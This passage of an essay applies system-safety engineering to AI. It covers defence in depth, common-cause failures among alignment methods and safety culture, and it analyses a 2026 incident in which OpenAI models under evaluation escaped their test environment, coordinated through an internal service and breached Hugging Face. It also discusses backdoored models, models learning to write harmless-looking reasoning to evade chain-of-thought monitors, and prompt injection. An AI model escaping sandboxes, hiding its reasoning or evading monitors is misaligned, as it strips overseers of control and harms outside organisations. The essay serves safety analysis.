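- *Separation of duties*: no one controls the whole process alone. One clerk adds a new supplier and another approves the first payment.
- *Loose coupling*: payments wait until the next morning, so people have time to stop a bad one.
- *Fail-safes*: the system fails gracefully. When an invoice looks unfamiliar, the agent holds it for a person to check.
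- *Transparency*: people can understand what the system is doing. The agent records a reason for every payment.

Least privilege and loose coupling come closest to Leveson's preference for removing a hazard over guarding against it. If an agent cannot change bank details, a forged letter asking it to do so does no damage, even if every filter misses the letter.

Applying this principle makes an AI agent less useful. AI developers call one strict form of it *sandboxing*, which means preventing an agent from affecting anything outside a closed environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates sandboxing as effective at limiting harm, but a sandboxed agent cannot do work that requires acting in the world. Fail-safes work only if there is a safe state to fall back on. Pausing is safe when an invoice can wait until Monday, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't simply stop where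 it is.

Separation of duties often relies on people, who may check less than their job requires. The same survey describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. The clerk who approves the agent's payments faces a similar problem, because pressing "approve" is nearly always easier than ringing the supplier.

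### When layers fail together

Defence in depth has become a common description of how AI companies try to make their systems safe. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists it among its core principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it in its plans against misuse. Its appeal is that independent layers are much more reliable together than alone. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so three layers with one nine of reliability each (90%) provide three nines together (99.9%).

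Dung and Mai considered two extreme cases. Ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always failed on the same occasions, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be better than all ten combined.

Real layers are somewhere in between. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a kind of message that none of the designers considered. That cause occurs 1% of the time. Otherwise each layer fails independently about 9.1% of the time, so all three fail together by chance roughly 0.07% of the time. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers, and reliability falls from 99.9% to about 98.9%.

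Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness only lowers the total to 1.01%, while keeping three layers and halving the shared failures lowers it to 0.59%. Engineers call these shared failures *common-cause failures*. Even when they are fairly rare, looking for shared weaknesses is more valuable than adding another layer.

Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which three AI safety methods failed together. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a *backdoor*, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Training on human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training could together fail to remove it. A developer who counted these methods as three layers of protection would have had less protection than three independent layers provide.

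The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth as using multiple independent layers and compares it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is perfect by itself. Developers increasingly combine a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs and with other monitors. These layers may be less independent than vaccination and hand-washing, which work by different mechanisms, because two of them may both be language models. A trick that fools one model may also fool the model monitoring it because, as the survey warns, separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities.

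One layer can also weaken another. Some monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If developers train the model until the monitor no longer flags this text, the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, which makes the monitor less informative even as it flags fewer problems.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends safety layers with partly independent observations, models and authority. In a warehouse robot, for instance, an emergency brake could have its own distance sensor, follow a simple fixed rule instead of the learned planner, and stop the motors without going through the planner. The brake would then still work if a camera failed or the planner made a mistake. Some connections between layers are still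 necessary, because an alarm is useless unless it reaches something that can act in time.

### Which alignment methods share their weaknesses

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail:

- *cost*: the method is too expensive, or makes the system too much less capable, for developers to adopt it;
- *capability*: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
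- *deception*: models begin early in training to pretend that they are aligned;
- *collusion*: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people;
- *emergent misalignment*: narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects;
- *evaluation*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- *generalisation*: a model carries the lessons of its alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

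| Method | How it is meant to work | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training favours answers that people rate highly | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
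| Representation engineering | Engineers adjust internal activations linked to traits such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AI helpers, whose combined work trains a stronger helper | Cost, generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add to current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai concluded that relying on these three alone is very risky. They were more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness the two clearly share in their table is dangerous generalisation. But they knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate, and nobody has established whether the two methods work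 together.

The table shows where methods might fail but not how often, and the three-layer calculation requires those failure rates. Two methods may both be vulnerable to deception but miss different deceptions. Cost differs from the other conditions because a second method cannot compensate for it. If a company finds Scientist AI too expensive, adding human feedback will not make it cheaper.

Some of the individual verdicts are doubtful too. Dung and Mai warn in the text of their paper that systems trained by iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, but their table marks the method as free of both problems. If the text is right, the method has four weaknesses instead of two, and they should not have named it with Scientist AI as having the fewest. They also judged that representation engineering could probably guard against emergent misalignment. When researchers tried a method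 of this kind on the damaged Llama model, more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory, and it is mainly useful for asking whether a new method's failures differ from those of existing methods. They proposed that research should often favour a method whose failures do differ, even if it fails more often. In the example with three layers, adding a fourth that fails half the time but is independent of the shared weakness would cut the total failure rate from 1.07% to about 0.54%. A fourth layer that fails only 10% of the time but shares the weakness would leave the rate at 1.01%.

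They considered only methods that work through training and design, and left out monitoring, testing and governance. By their reasoning, these are promising additions because they are so different from the methods considered. A filter, a monitor and a cautious regulator are unlikely to fail for the same technical reason as alignment training. This reasoning is a better argument for the four research areas of 2021 than the one Hendrycks and his colleagues gave at the time.

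The layers may still fail for the same organisational reason. A company falling behind a rival might shorten its tests, loosen its filters and shrink its safety team in the same month, weakening all three layers. An analyst using Leveson's control structure would look for this shared cause, which a comparison of technical methods would not reveal.

### Spreading effort across a field

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted the research field to diversify for a related reason. They argued that an individual can sensibly specialise, but that if the whole field puts its resources into the approach with the highest expected value and that approach fails, the field has nothing left. They compared this to an investor who holds only one asset.

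Their cautionary example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The safety community had concentrated on it because it seemed the most general approach to building intelligent agents, while the wider field was making more progress by other means. But abandoning reinforcement learning in 2022 would also have been a mistake, which supports diversification in a way they may not have expected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reinforcement learning from human feedback is the principal way of fine-tuning models to be helpful and harmless.

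A reader of their post on the Alignment Forum, who worked on interpretability (the study of how networks work internally), objected to the comparison with finance. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible results, and accept a lower average return in exchange. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has no reason to make that trade, because only the probability of the catastrophe matters. The reader thought researchers should instead consider what they are good at, and whether an extra person adds more or less to an area than the person before. A lone researcher gets little done, so at first each new person may add more than the last. If alignment work helps only when it is fully mature, it could even be correct to put all the effort into one area.

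Diversification can lower the probability of catastrophe itself, not just the variance in outcomes, when returns to funding diminish. Suppose full funding gives one approach a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe and another a 20% chance, that either success would be enough, and that the two succeed or fail independently. If half the funding still gives chances of 20% and 15%, splitting the money gives a 1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 32% chance of prevention, slightly better than the 30% from funding only the first approach. Splitting can be a bad mistake when returns increase, for example because each approach needs a large team. If half the funding gives chances of only 10% and 7%, the combined chance falls to about 16%.

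The argument for a varied portfolio that holds up best is that nobody knows enough yet to rely on one approach. The reader agreed that variety probably helps people learn which approaches are worth pursuing. Hendrycks and Woodside added that it lets researchers work before anyone has settled the big disputes, such as how suddenly advanced AI will arrive. It also gives developers something to switch to. Dung and Mai suggested keeping some methods in reserve, such as a way of training systems that don't resist being shut down, in case current training produces systems that resist. Hendrycks and Mazeika made a similar case by quoting the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are "lying around".

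Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that a good outcome depends on many factors that multiply together. These include a technical solution, its cost, the safety culture of the laboratory that first builds very advanced AI, and whether everyone else uses the solution. They wrote that a field that works only on the most important factor is essentially setting the others to zero, which makes the whole product zero.

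But a factor that nobody works on keeps its default value rather than falling to zero. A laboratory, for example, has some safety culture even if no researcher studies the subject. Suppose a good outcome needs three things, each with a 50% chance by default, so the overall chance is 12.5%. With enough effort to add 40 percentage points in total, the field could raise one factor to 90%, which would raise the overall chance to 22.5%. Spreading the effort evenly would raise it to about 25%, which is only slightly better in this example.

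If the three chances are 20%, 80% and 80%, the advice reverses. The same effort raises the overall chance from about 13% to 38% if it all goes into the weakest factor, but only to 29% if the field spreads it evenly. Multiplication is a reason to find the weakest factor that people have the resources to improve, and sometimes to concentrate on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own advice to individual researchers is closer to this, since they recommended comparing problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability "on the margin", meaning by how much one more researcher would achieve.

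Hendrycks and Woodside also suggested that working on all the factors would provide defence in depth, but factors that are all necessary combine differently from layers that back each other up. If success needs three independent things and each is 90% likely, the overall chance is only 73%, because a single failure ruins it. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of accidents together stop 99.9%, because an accident has to get past all of them. AI safety involves both structures. A filter on the model's answer can catch what a filter on the user's question misses, but even a good filter is useless unless the company is willing to switch it on. A funder who confuses the two structures will greatly overestimate or underestimate how safe the whole system is.

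### Reliability without safety, and safety without reliability

The formula for nines does not specify what counts as success. More nines mean more safety by definition if *p* is the probability of getting through a year without a catastrophe, but the connection is much looser if *p* is the probability that a model does its task correctly. Leveson made this point when she wrote that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika switched between these meanings when they wrote of adding nines of reliability "to approach ideal safety".

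Dobbe uses predictive policing to explain why reliability is not enough. Developers build a model to predict criminal activity and use technical measures to keep its outputs fair. If the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, officers using the model will keep making more arrests there, and retraining the model on those arrests will bring the bias back. Because the bias comes from the interaction between the police and the model, no check on the model alone can prevent it. Making the model more accurate on these records might only improve its predictions of where the police already go.

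A system can be safe without being reliable. A lift that often gets stuck between floors is unreliable, but nobody falls as long as the brakes hold. Dobbe sees two possible responses to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the car's automated system failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The manufacturer could improve the vision system until it detects such lorries, or it could reduce the risk without making the vision system more reliable, by allowing its use only where its mistakes cannot put anyone in danger.

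Dobbe is also wary of describing safety mainly in terms of probability. Developers train most AI systems to be right as often as possible on some measure, which combines many different dangerous situations into a single number without describing any of them. He would rather assume that the model will fail and examine what happens next. Hendrycks and Mazeika's fail-safes serve the same purpose, so the disagreement is more about what should be measured than about design.

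A developer who follows Leveson still needs very high reliability, but in fewer parts of the system. A lift can stall every week and still be safe, but its brakes must almost never fail. When a system has a safe state, its safety depends on the reliability of the parts that bring it there. Hendrycks was right that safety is hard to achieve without high reliability when there is no safe state, as with an airliner's flight controls. He and Woodside also saw an indirect benefit in building highly reliable systems, because it teaches engineers to think about rare and extreme events, which improving typical accuracy does not.

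### Making attacks expensive

Failure rates from ordinary use are a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who searches for the rare inputs that cause failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore proposed making attacks harder rather than aiming for perfect security. Each weakness that engineers remove forces an attacker to spend more effort finding another. Some attackers will give up, and others will manage only weaker attacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika took the idea from military and information security, where people defend against powerful opponents without expecting to become invulnerable. They hoped it would also apply to a powerful AI system looking for weaknesses.

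In the example with three layers, an attacker whose attempts were independent of each other would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get past independent layers, but only about 93 if the layers had the shared weakness. Each additional nine multiplies the average number of attempts by ten. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they will probably need fewer attempts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains some evidence that attacking AI models has become harder. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. According to developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high. Many leading models also resist most older attacks, such as writing a harmful request in Morse code or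 in a language that is rare in the training data. But attackers keep finding new ones, and one public initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Making attacks harder protects a system best when every attacker has to overcome the difficulty. Once somebody publishes a trick that works, others can copy it with little effort until the developer responds. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or close accounts. If the developer has publicly released the weights, users can remove the safeguards much more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model. Making attacks harder step by step therefore requires the developer to still control the system when someone finds the next weakness.

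## Safety culture in AI laboratories and in the research field

A company's safety culture partly determines whether it uses the safeguards it has. Hendrycks and Mazeika, like Hendrycks and Woodside, gave culture more weight than any other diffuse factor. They based this on Leveson, whom their 2022 texts quote as calling safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents".

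Leveson said this in a 2020 workshop talk introducing STAMP, so the quotation is an experienced engineer's judgement, offered without data. A good reason to agree with her is that culture affects how well the other factors work. A safety team with a generous budget achieves little if managers ignore its findings, and a monitor with few false alarms helps only if someone wants to know about the real ones. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves were slightly more cautious. They thought culture was probably one of the most important factors, and that it was hard to change.

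### Five habits and the evidence for them

Hendrycks and Woodside took their picture of a good culture from the research on high-reliability organisations, and listed five habits. The accident at Three Mile Island can illustrate what each one asks of people:

- *Preoccupation with failure*: people look for rare and hidden failures, and treat a near miss as a warning. Earlier stuck valves at other plants gave such a warning.
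- *Reluctance to simplify*: people distrust a neat story about what went wrong. The reactor's builder offered such a story when it blamed one valve and the operators.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: people watch what the system is actually doing. The plant's operators could not see that the valve was still open.
- *Commitment to resilience*: people adapt quickly and try new ideas when something unexpected happens. The operators kept applying their usual rule about the pressuriser to a situation it did not fit.
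- *Flexible structure*: news can reach anyone who needs it without following fixed reporting lines. The memo about Davis-Besse did not get out of the builder's company in time.

Accident investigators are confident that safety culture matters. Sumwalt (2020) chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, when he wrote *Attributes of a Healthy Safety Culture*. He considered the commitment of top management probably the most important part of such a culture.

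The evidence that culture reduces accidents is thinner. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of past disasters for AI developers, mentions SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for checking the quality of work on submarine hulls. Since the programme began, the navy has lost only one submarine under it in an accident, the USS Scorpion, whose overhaul the navy had shortened by leaving out safety-critical work. The record is impressive, but SUBSAFE consists of checks as well as attitudes, and we cannot tell from a single loss which mattered.

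Experiments have tested only parts of a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues cite research suggesting that some kinds of team training can improve safety substantially when they help people get past rank and rigid roles. They also cite experiments in which assigning someone to argue the opposite case had little effect, because the dissent was not genuine. No experiment has randomly assigned good and bad cultures to nuclear plants, and comparisons between existing companies can mislead, because having few accidents may make managers calm and open about problems, rather than the reverse.

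AI laboratories won't supply the missing data soon. Suppose ten laboratories operate for five years, and the chance of a serious accident is 2% per laboratory per year with a poor culture and 1% with a good one. The chance that all ten avoid an accident would be 36% with a poor culture and 61% with a good one. A clean record would be weak evidence of a good culture, even though a good culture halves the risk. Researchers would learn more from earlier signs, such as how many problems staff report and what managers do about them.

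### The plan for changing a research field

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to improve the culture of machine-learning research as a whole. They thought it unrealistic to make safety a community norm before researchers knew what safety work looked like, which required clearly defined problems with metrics. Researchers also needed tools that made the work easy and concrete tasks that were not too risky to take on. Grants, workshops and prizes would fund these tasks and draw attention to them. Hendrycks and Woodside saw the main bottleneck as a shortage of interesting problems that researchers could start on immediately, and of money for those who took them up.

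Leading researchers mattered especially because experiments on the most advanced systems were becoming so expensive that very few people would soon direct them. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted more of these people, including those in China, to support safety, and wanted to train safety-minded newcomers to join them. They doubted that money would win over the existing leaders. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three pioneers of deep learning, still held university posts in 2022 alongside their jobs at Meta and Google. The third, Yoshua Bengio, worked entirely in academia, although companies would have paid him more. Such people choose problems that interest them, so safety research had to include interesting problems.

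Hendrycks and Woodside also advised safety advocates to contribute much more than they complain. Many top researchers are optimistic about technology and tend to dismiss warnings from people who have contributed little to the field. Advocates should therefore produce work that machine-learning researchers recognise as good. Appeals to the wider public could help too, as long as they were not so extreme that they turned researchers against the subject.

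The advice to contribute to the field before giving warnings is shrewd for winning over a profession, but it makes a warning's reception depend on the status of the person who gives it. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The first person to notice a hazard in an AI system may be a contractor or a user, and researchers will learn of it late if they wait for that person to contribute first.

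Metrics also had a drawback, because many safety benchmarks turned out to track general ability. Researchers could therefore work on the new tasks in good faith without making anything safer. Bengio, at least, has since led the *International AI Safety Report*, though this may be unrelated to benchmarks or prizes.

### Critics as a threat and as a resource

Hendrycks and Woodside also wrote that criticisms from outside "threaten to derail safety culture", and thought it necessary, though tricky, to offer a different perspective. Critics believed that AI safety took attention away from fairness and bias and gave too little priority to present inequalities of power. Some connected AI safety with *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Others objected to the influence of billionaires who fund effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective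 ways of doing good.

To critics, this looks like a failure of safety culture. Kroll and colleagues draw on the same accident research as Hendrycks, but reject questions about risk from AI as such or from future inventions, especially when they distract from systems already in use. According to a study they quote, AI safety researchers have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored work outside their own ideological and disciplinary boundaries.

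A hospital algorithm that used past spending as a measure of illness underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the American health system spends less on them. Researchers who expose such errors are doing what a safety culture requires. Kroll and colleagues call organisations that discourage them "no bad news" organisations, and count this attitude among the recurring causes of disasters.

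The critics are partly unfair to Hendrycks. They cite his 2021 paper as an example of the belief that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety, yet he and his co-authors argued largely from the history of aircraft and the internet. But Hendrycks and Woodside had their own reason to value the critics, because people who are reluctant to simplify, as the second habit requires, should want to hear from somebody who thinks they have misunderstood the problem.

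### Organisational risk

In 2023 the same three authors, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, applied the idea to companies. Their *Catastrophic Risks from AI* divided the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Listing organisational risks separately implied that a company could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant harm and it faced no pressure from rivals.

Their examples of accidents that happened without much competition were Challenger, which NASA launched after the space race had largely faded, and Chernobyl, a state-run plant. Kroll and colleagues, however, describe pressure to produce at Chernobyl. The Soviet leadership had demanded faster construction of nuclear plants, and on the night of the accident the staff delayed a safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their quarterly quotas. Both accounts can be right, because an organization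 without competitors can still face deadlines and quotas. Ending the race between AI companies would therefore remove only one source of haste.

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave an example from AI. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when someone cleaning up the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

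Their proposals for companies were mostly about who decides and on what evidence:

- Outside *red teams*, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should inform decisions about release.
- A company should have to give positive evidence that a training plan is safe before it begins.
- Developers should release a model in stages and fix its failures before more people can use it.
- A chief risk officer should review important decisions, and internal auditors should report directly to the board.
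- At least 30% of research scientists should work on safety. They cited an estimate of fifty papers on general capabilities for every paper on safety.

They illustrated the danger with a story about a chief risk officer hired only to satisfy regulators. The officer warns that the company's next model could help hackers, but the other executives overrule the warning. A hacker then gets further into a bank's network than any hacker before, but the attack fails, and the executives take this as proof that their safeguards work. The officer resigns, the company appoints somebody more agreeable, and terrorists use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

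The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, called this pattern the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people accept a defect as normal because it has not yet caused visible harm. The story also shows a weakness in the proposals, since the company already has a chief risk officer and the role makes no difference.

### The price of caution

Safety measures use resources that a company could otherwise spend on competing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced that summer had a computing overhead of about 20%. If every monitored task needs a fifth more computing power, a company with a fixed supply of computing power completes about 17% fewer tasks. A rival that leaves out the monitoring can use that computing power to improve its model, and customers and investors may prefer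 the result. The careful company then has to lower its standards or fall behind, and if it falls far enough behind, its good safety culture no longer protects anyone.

Other industries have also faced a conflict between safety and profit. The US National Academies observe that an airline can be perfectly safe only by not flying, yet some companies have been both very safe and profitable. Their example is the aluminium producer Alcoa, which had a remarkable record on both under Paul O'Neill from 1989 to 2000. Kroll and colleagues argue that companies in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power changed once they recognised that their survival depended on safe practices. They also note that AI experts are scarce enough to choose their employers, and that some leave companies they think are not serious about safety, which gives a careful laboratory an advantage in hiring.

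Alcoa is not a close precedent for AI companies, however. An injured worker can stop a production line and a crash can frighten away an airline's passengers, so a careless company in those industries is itself harmed by its accidents. The harm from an AI system may fall mostly on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for example from regulation. They point to aviation and medicine, where protected reporting systems let people disclose hazards without endangering their careers.

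### Whether anyone can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues also object to people who agree that safety culture matters and want to acquire one. They follow the sociologist Susan Silbey, who noted that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that somebody can install. In their view, culture makes certain actions acceptable, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but does not make them happen. The override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers were able to warn repeatedly about the cold, but their warnings did not determine the decision.

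A company can keep detailed records that nobody uses, or appoint an official critic who lacks information, independence and influence. Either may reassure outsiders without reducing the risk. The X-Risk Sheet is open to this objection because it gives nobody the power to act on the answers.

James Reason was more hopeful that people could build a safety culture deliberately. In *Achieving a safe culture*, he asked whether they could engineer its ingredients and concentrated on two: a *reporting culture*, in which staff disclose mistakes and near misses, and a *just culture*, in which staff trust the organisation to treat them fairly when they do.

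Kroll and colleagues describe *site reliability engineering*, a practice that software companies built deliberately. A company decides in advance how much failure it will accept from an online service. If it aims to keep the service available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, an allowance called the *error budget*. When failures exceed the agreed threshold, the team can delay new features. Senior managers can often overrule the delay, but the engineers deliberately make this difficult and require a written review afterwards.

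The rule works because the managers accepted it before they had a particular launch to defend. They also had a commercial reason to accept it, since an unreliable service loses customers. A company can therefore adopt a rule that settles in advance who may stop a release and when. Managers are harder to persuade when the rule protects people who are not their customers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

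In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI staff noticed in May that AI agents had found a way to reach the internet and one another through an internal service. The company blocked that route, but the agents found others. Their heavy use of the service caused an outage in early July, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know that the agents had been using the service as a message board, or what this meant. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI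 from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's admission that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also monitored the tests poorly. Booth, quoted in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, said that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the safeguards on its public models would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. In a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire*, it also estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

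Two of the five habits were plainly missing. Nobody was watching operations closely, and what some staff learned in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. But Leveson's model leads to much the same diagnosis without reference to culture. In its terms, the company lacked adequate feedback from the process it was supposed to control.

The best evidence that culture mattered comes from a *New York Times* report of 29 September, partly reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Months before that incident, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

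This account relies on messages that the newspaper saw and on workers it did not name. Hindsight also makes any warning look more important than it did when it arrived, as Perrow argued about the safety reports from American nuclear plants. But those reports described particular faults, and managers had to guess which mattered. The OpenAI employees described a general lack of monitoring, and the executives could have corrected it without predicting which test would go wrong.

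If the report is accurate, it also shows a gap in the 2022 plan. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to change what researchers believed and worked on. The two employees already cared about safety and told the right people about the problem, but could not make them act. The company needed something closer to an error budget, such as a rule that no test begins without a working monitor.

### Who investigated, and what they could see

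Outsiders know much more about the agents than about the managers. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had the right to redact their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. The version on Redwood Research's site gives the period they covered as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the signs that staff had noticed in May.

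Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report contains essentially nothing about what the company's employees were thinking. An air crash investigator would want to know who learned of the problem in May, whom they told, and why nobody connected it with the outage. METR has since asked for more access in future investigations, including the ability to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation wanted AI companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has.

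The common description of the models as "rogue" may also have drawn attention away from management. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She argued that the AI had pursued its assigned task, with a faulty reward function and access that people had given it. The word has some basis, since nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But blaming a rogue model can end an inquiry too early, as blaming the operators did after Three Mile Island.

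Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the breaches had affected three organisations, and that Anthropic attributed them to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic had apparently not noticed some of the breaches for months. Because two rival companies made such similar mistakes, the cause is unlikely to be one company's managers alone. Developers across the field seem to have treated evaluations as safe, although they deliberately give models dangerous tasks during them and often relax the models' safeguards.

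### Pauses and promises

Both companies then slowed some of their work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was responding to the break-in and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability defined in its own safety rules. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

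These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes caution impossible. Two leading companies gave up time while competing with each other, and both stayed competitive. But the pauses lasted only weeks, followed a public embarrassment, and happened at the same time, so neither company gave its closest rival much of an advantage. A company that had to pause alone, before any accident, because of bad results in its own tests would face a harder decision.

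Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, once contained a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

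The change can be defended on the grounds that if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one will have the most advanced model. But carrying on helps only if the careful company is in fact safer and can use its position to make everyone safer, and Hendrycks and Mazeika were sceptical of similar reasoning in 2022. The new condition also excuses the company from pausing when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic did pause some work six months later, but by choice. Kroll and colleagues would see an important difference between a voluntary pause and one the company had committed to, because without a prior commitment an organisation has to argue the matter again each time.

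OpenAI moved some way in the other direction. In its technical report, it promised more monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The company also required *safety cases*, structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended in 2023. It monitored all internal uses in which a model could operate tools, and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It admitted that these requirements slowed its releases. But it wrote only that an internal advisory group "may" review its decisions and that a board committee oversees them. This leaves open whether a reviewer can block a release that managers want.

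David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left because he thought such changes did not go deep enough. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI waits for problems to appear and then fixes them, and that AI companies should learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation. He had considered staying to fight for a different approach, but the company was moving too fast. Changing a culture can take several years, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Making excellence possible*, and OpenAI released its next flagship model less than two months after the break-in.

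## System safety for harms already occurring, and the dispute over which harms count

Robinson's advice that AI companies should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation doesn't specify what they should learn. Dobbe's 2022 chapter gives one answer, taking seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and drawing a consequence for AI from each.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
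|---|---|
| A system can be safe with unreliable parts and unsafe with reliable ones | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the place its data come from |
| A chain of events cannot describe an accident adequately | State the constraints that must hold, and who enforces each |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to describe risk | Write down what the system controls, what it can observe and what it must never do |
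| Operators' errors come from the surroundings they work in | Bring together how designers, operators and affected people understand the system |
| Reliable software can be unsafe | Include suppliers and computing platforms in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep checking through audits, investigations and reports |
| Blame gets in the way of safety | Let people report problems without fear |

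The lessons overlap a good deal, and Dobbe supports them with cases instead of statistics. Of these cases, a car crash and a welfare scandal best test how much his method explains.

### The Tesla crash of 2016

On 7 May 2016 a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour without braking, and its driver died. He had been using Autopilot, which controls the car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane while the driver supervises. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data from Tesla. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The display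 showed seven warnings to hold the wheel, and a chime followed six of them. Each time he apparently touched the wheel just enough to reset the warnings. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to ten seconds before the impact.

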